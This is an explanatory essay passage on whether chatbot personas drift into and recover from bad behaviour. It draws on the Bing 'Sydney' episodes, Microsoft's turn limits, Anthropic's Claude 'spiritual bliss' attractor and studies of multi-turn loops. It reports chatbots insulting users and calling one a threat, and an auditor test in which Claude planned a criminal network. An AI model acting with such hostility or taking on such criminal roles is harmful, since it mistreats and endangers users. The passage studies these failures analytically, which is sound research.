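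This kind of selection can hide many recoveries. Suppose that 1,000 conversations turned rude and half of them later recovered. If users posted one in ten of those that stayed rude and one in 500 of those that recovered, readers would see 50 conversations that stayed rude and one that recovered. They might easily conclude that the chatbot never recovered.

Short transcripts cause a similar problem. The published extracts from the *Avatar* conversation contain only four replies after the complaint about wasted time. If the chatbot had a 20% chance of becoming polite again at each reply, there would still be a 41% chance of it staying rude in all four.

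Another famous example doesn't test persistence, because the chatbot apparently had no earlier rudeness of its own to continue. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked for its honest opinion of him and whether its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web, found his posts about the instructions, and called him a potential threat. This was apparently its first reply, since it introduced itself, which the leaked instructions told it to do only at the start of a conversation.

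His case also shows that once people had written about the chatbot's bad behaviour, a web search could put their descriptions into its context as evidence about its character. In the Associated Press conversation, it complained about past news coverage of its mistakes. A user trying to bring back the polite persona might therefore have had to counter search results as well as the chatbot's earlier replies.

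Publicity can't have been the original cause, though. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to a complaint posted on a Microsoft forum in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched. The chatbot had told the user that it didn't need or want their feedback.

To estimate how often a persona goes wrong, researchers need a sample of all conversations, not just the memorable ones. Anthropic did something like this for its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in tests. It screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model. An automated tool found signs of distress in 0.55% of them and of great happiness in 0.71%. The most common cause of apparent distress was repeated requests for harmful or graphic content, and ordinary refusals seemed to become more emotional when users persisted.

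These figures give a rate, which the Bing screenshots can't. But the rate is per conversation, not per turn, so it doesn't show whether the model calmed down when the user stopped.

### Microsoft's limit on turns

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that the chatbot could become repetitive, or be provoked into an unintended tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Its explanations were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

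In the *Avatar* conversation, the user's messages were much milder than the chatbot's replies, but the chatbot didn't become any milder. If it had mainly been reflecting the user's tone, a friendly user should have been able to calm it down, so mirroring can't be the whole explanation, at least in that case.

Microsoft responded by keeping conversations short. In a second post under the same title, it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. The company reported that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* reports that the company soon raised the session limit to ten turns. In its April description of the safeguards, Microsoft called the problem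 "conversational drift".

The limit worked by removing context, the only repair that succeeded in every one of Shnaidman's tests. It prevented rude replies from accumulating and deleted any that had appeared, so its success doesn't show whether the model could have recovered with those replies still in its context. The limit also couldn't have prevented a threat like the one von Hagen received, which didn't depend on a long conversation.

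Sydney may also be a poor guide to current models. Willison guessed from the leaked instructions that Microsoft had shaped the chatbot mainly through written instructions, instead of training it on human feedback as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. If he was right, Sydney's polite persona had less of an initial advantage than the Assistant has in a modern chat model, and we should expect it to return more slowly.

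### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Researchers can also look for attractors by letting two copies of a model talk to each other. No user changes the subject or supplies contrary evidence, so any tendency in the model has time to develop.

Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, using open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence, then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty space that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

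Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and writes that it appeared without intentional training for it. The conversations fit one part of the definition of an attractor, since many of them ended up in the same place. An attractor must also draw the process back after a small push, and these conversations didn't include one. We don't know what would have happened if someone had interrupted the silence with an unrelated question.

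The result also depended on the models having to continue. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the emojis or the silence.

Some of Anthropic's safety tests are more relevant to bad personas because an automated auditor gave Claude a task or role that was sometimes harmful. Claude still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In the published example, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops. It later reflected on the profound beauty of the system, and ended with short Zen-like verses about a gateless gate.

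This could not have happened if the criminal planner persona had been an absorbing state. The planner's words were still evidence for a villain, and nobody had given Claude an innocent explanation for them.

This wasn't a recovery in the usual sense, though, because Claude moved from one unusual character to another instead of returning to the Assistant. The example shows that a villain can end up this way, but we can't tell how often it happens because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 13% began with harmful roles.

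Anthropic had observed no other state comparable to this one, so the strongest attractor it found in Claude was strange but friendly. Because a model can tend strongly to settle into one kind of character without that character being an antagonist, the tendency alone is not evidence for waluigis.

### How a small tendency could grow

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that the conversations amplify a very small bias. It compares them to an experiment in which people repeatedly asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image. Each copy changed the image only slightly but in a consistent direction, and after hundreds of copies it had become a grotesque caricature.

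According to the essay, training Claude to be kind, curious and open-minded made it faintly resemble a hippie. This has no noticeable effect on an answer about flatworm genetics. But when two copies talk only to each other, each responds to the other's slightly spiritual tone with a slightly more spiritual one. If each message were 5% more effusive than the last (an invented figure), the conversation would be almost 19 times as effusive after 60 increases.

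This would also explain why ordinary users rarely see the bliss state, since their questions keep bringing the model back to other subjects. The essay presents the explanation as a theory and doesn't report an experiment testing it.

A steady drift in one direction doesn't necessarily violate the martingale property, under which a Bayesian model's beliefs shouldn't move predictably when it reads its own text. That property applies to the model's beliefs about who is speaking, and a single character can still change in a predictable way. Two enthusiastic AIs with complete freedom may be the sort of characters who would end up talking about cosmic unity. The drift is compatible with either a small systematic error in the model or a correct prediction about an unusual pair of characters.

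If errors are responsible, a different model's errors could in principle lean toward hostility, and repeated small steps would then make it hostile. Nardo's conclusion might be true of such a model, but the cause would be a bias in its training, not the ability of villains to pretend to be good.

### Other models and other partners

Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) took six models from six companies and ran 60-message conversations between copies of each model. Several of the models reached the state.

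They then placed test questions after the finished conversations, including harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology. The models responded more safely after a conversation than without one, and most safely after conversations that had reached the bliss state. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were drifting towards a waluigi during these long, unsupervised conversations.

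The experiment shows that a persona can be strange without being dangerous. It doesn't show that a model would recover from a bad persona by talking to itself, because the conversations started out friendly.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had two copies of a model debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one in favour and one against. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart, until each model's replies ended up in their own typical region. The pattern was similar when both copies had neutral roles and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

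The paper also reports that every model had a separation score above 1, but the score can't be lower than 1. It is the average squared distance between two models' end points, divided by the average squared distance of one model's end points from their own centre. Two models with exactly the same spread of end points would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates are better evidence that the end regions are real.

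When the researchers paired different models, the conversations often ended differently than when a model talked to itself. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Where a model usually ends up therefore depends partly on its partner.

This makes it less likely that the end points are traps, but it doesn't test whether a model can escape one, because the mixed pairs were together from the first turn. To test whether a partner can get a model out, researchers would need to let two copies of the model settle into an end point and then replace one copy with a different model.

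### Pushing a loop out of its pattern

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* comes closer to testing escape. GPT-4o mini kept extending its own text until it settled into a pattern, and the researcher then inserted 5 to 3,000 tokens. The patterns were groups of texts with similar embeddings, so two patterns could differ in subject or style without involving different characters.

Two undisturbed loops with the same prompt ended in different patterns about 35% of the time, purely because of random sampling. Adding about 40 tokens of text, written to look like a natural continuation, to one of the loops raised that rate to 50%. With longer additions of up to 400 tokens, the rate levelled off at about 67%, so the added text accounted for at most 32 percentage points. Similarly, in anecdotes about chatbots, a bot that changes its tone after a user's remark might have done so anyway.

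Loops were more likely to stay out of their old pattern when they kept their full history. After a push of 400 tokens, about 36% of loops with limited memory left the pattern and stayed out, compared with about 50% of those with their full history. A push of 1,500 tokens raised the full-history figure to 75–80%.

The probable reason is that the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps in the loop with limited memory, but stayed there in the loop with the full history. As in Shnaidman's experiment, the effect of a push lasted mainly while its text was still in the context. The model's own later text could preserve some of the change after that, since a minority of the loops with limited memory didn't go back.

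Loops also left the old pattern more easily than they settled in the new one. With the full history, only 51% of loops were still in the pattern they had entered just after a push of 1,500 tokens. This fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens, but most of the dip disappeared when the loops ran for another 50 steps. The dip therefore seems to come mainly from when the researcher measured the loops, rather than from very large pushes undoing themselves.

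The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. At high doses, 74–79% of loops ended and did not resume after varied text, compared with 54–58% after a single repeated passage. The paper suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. Another possible explanation is that a repeated passage adds little new evidence, much as later examples count for less in the formula Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas.

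None of these patterns was good or bad, and the researcher pushed each loop only once, so the experiment doesn't compare leaving a pattern with returning to it. A loop with a short memory is harder to divert permanently with a single message, but the paper points out that it is also harder to correct once it has drifted, because the correction will drop out of memory too.
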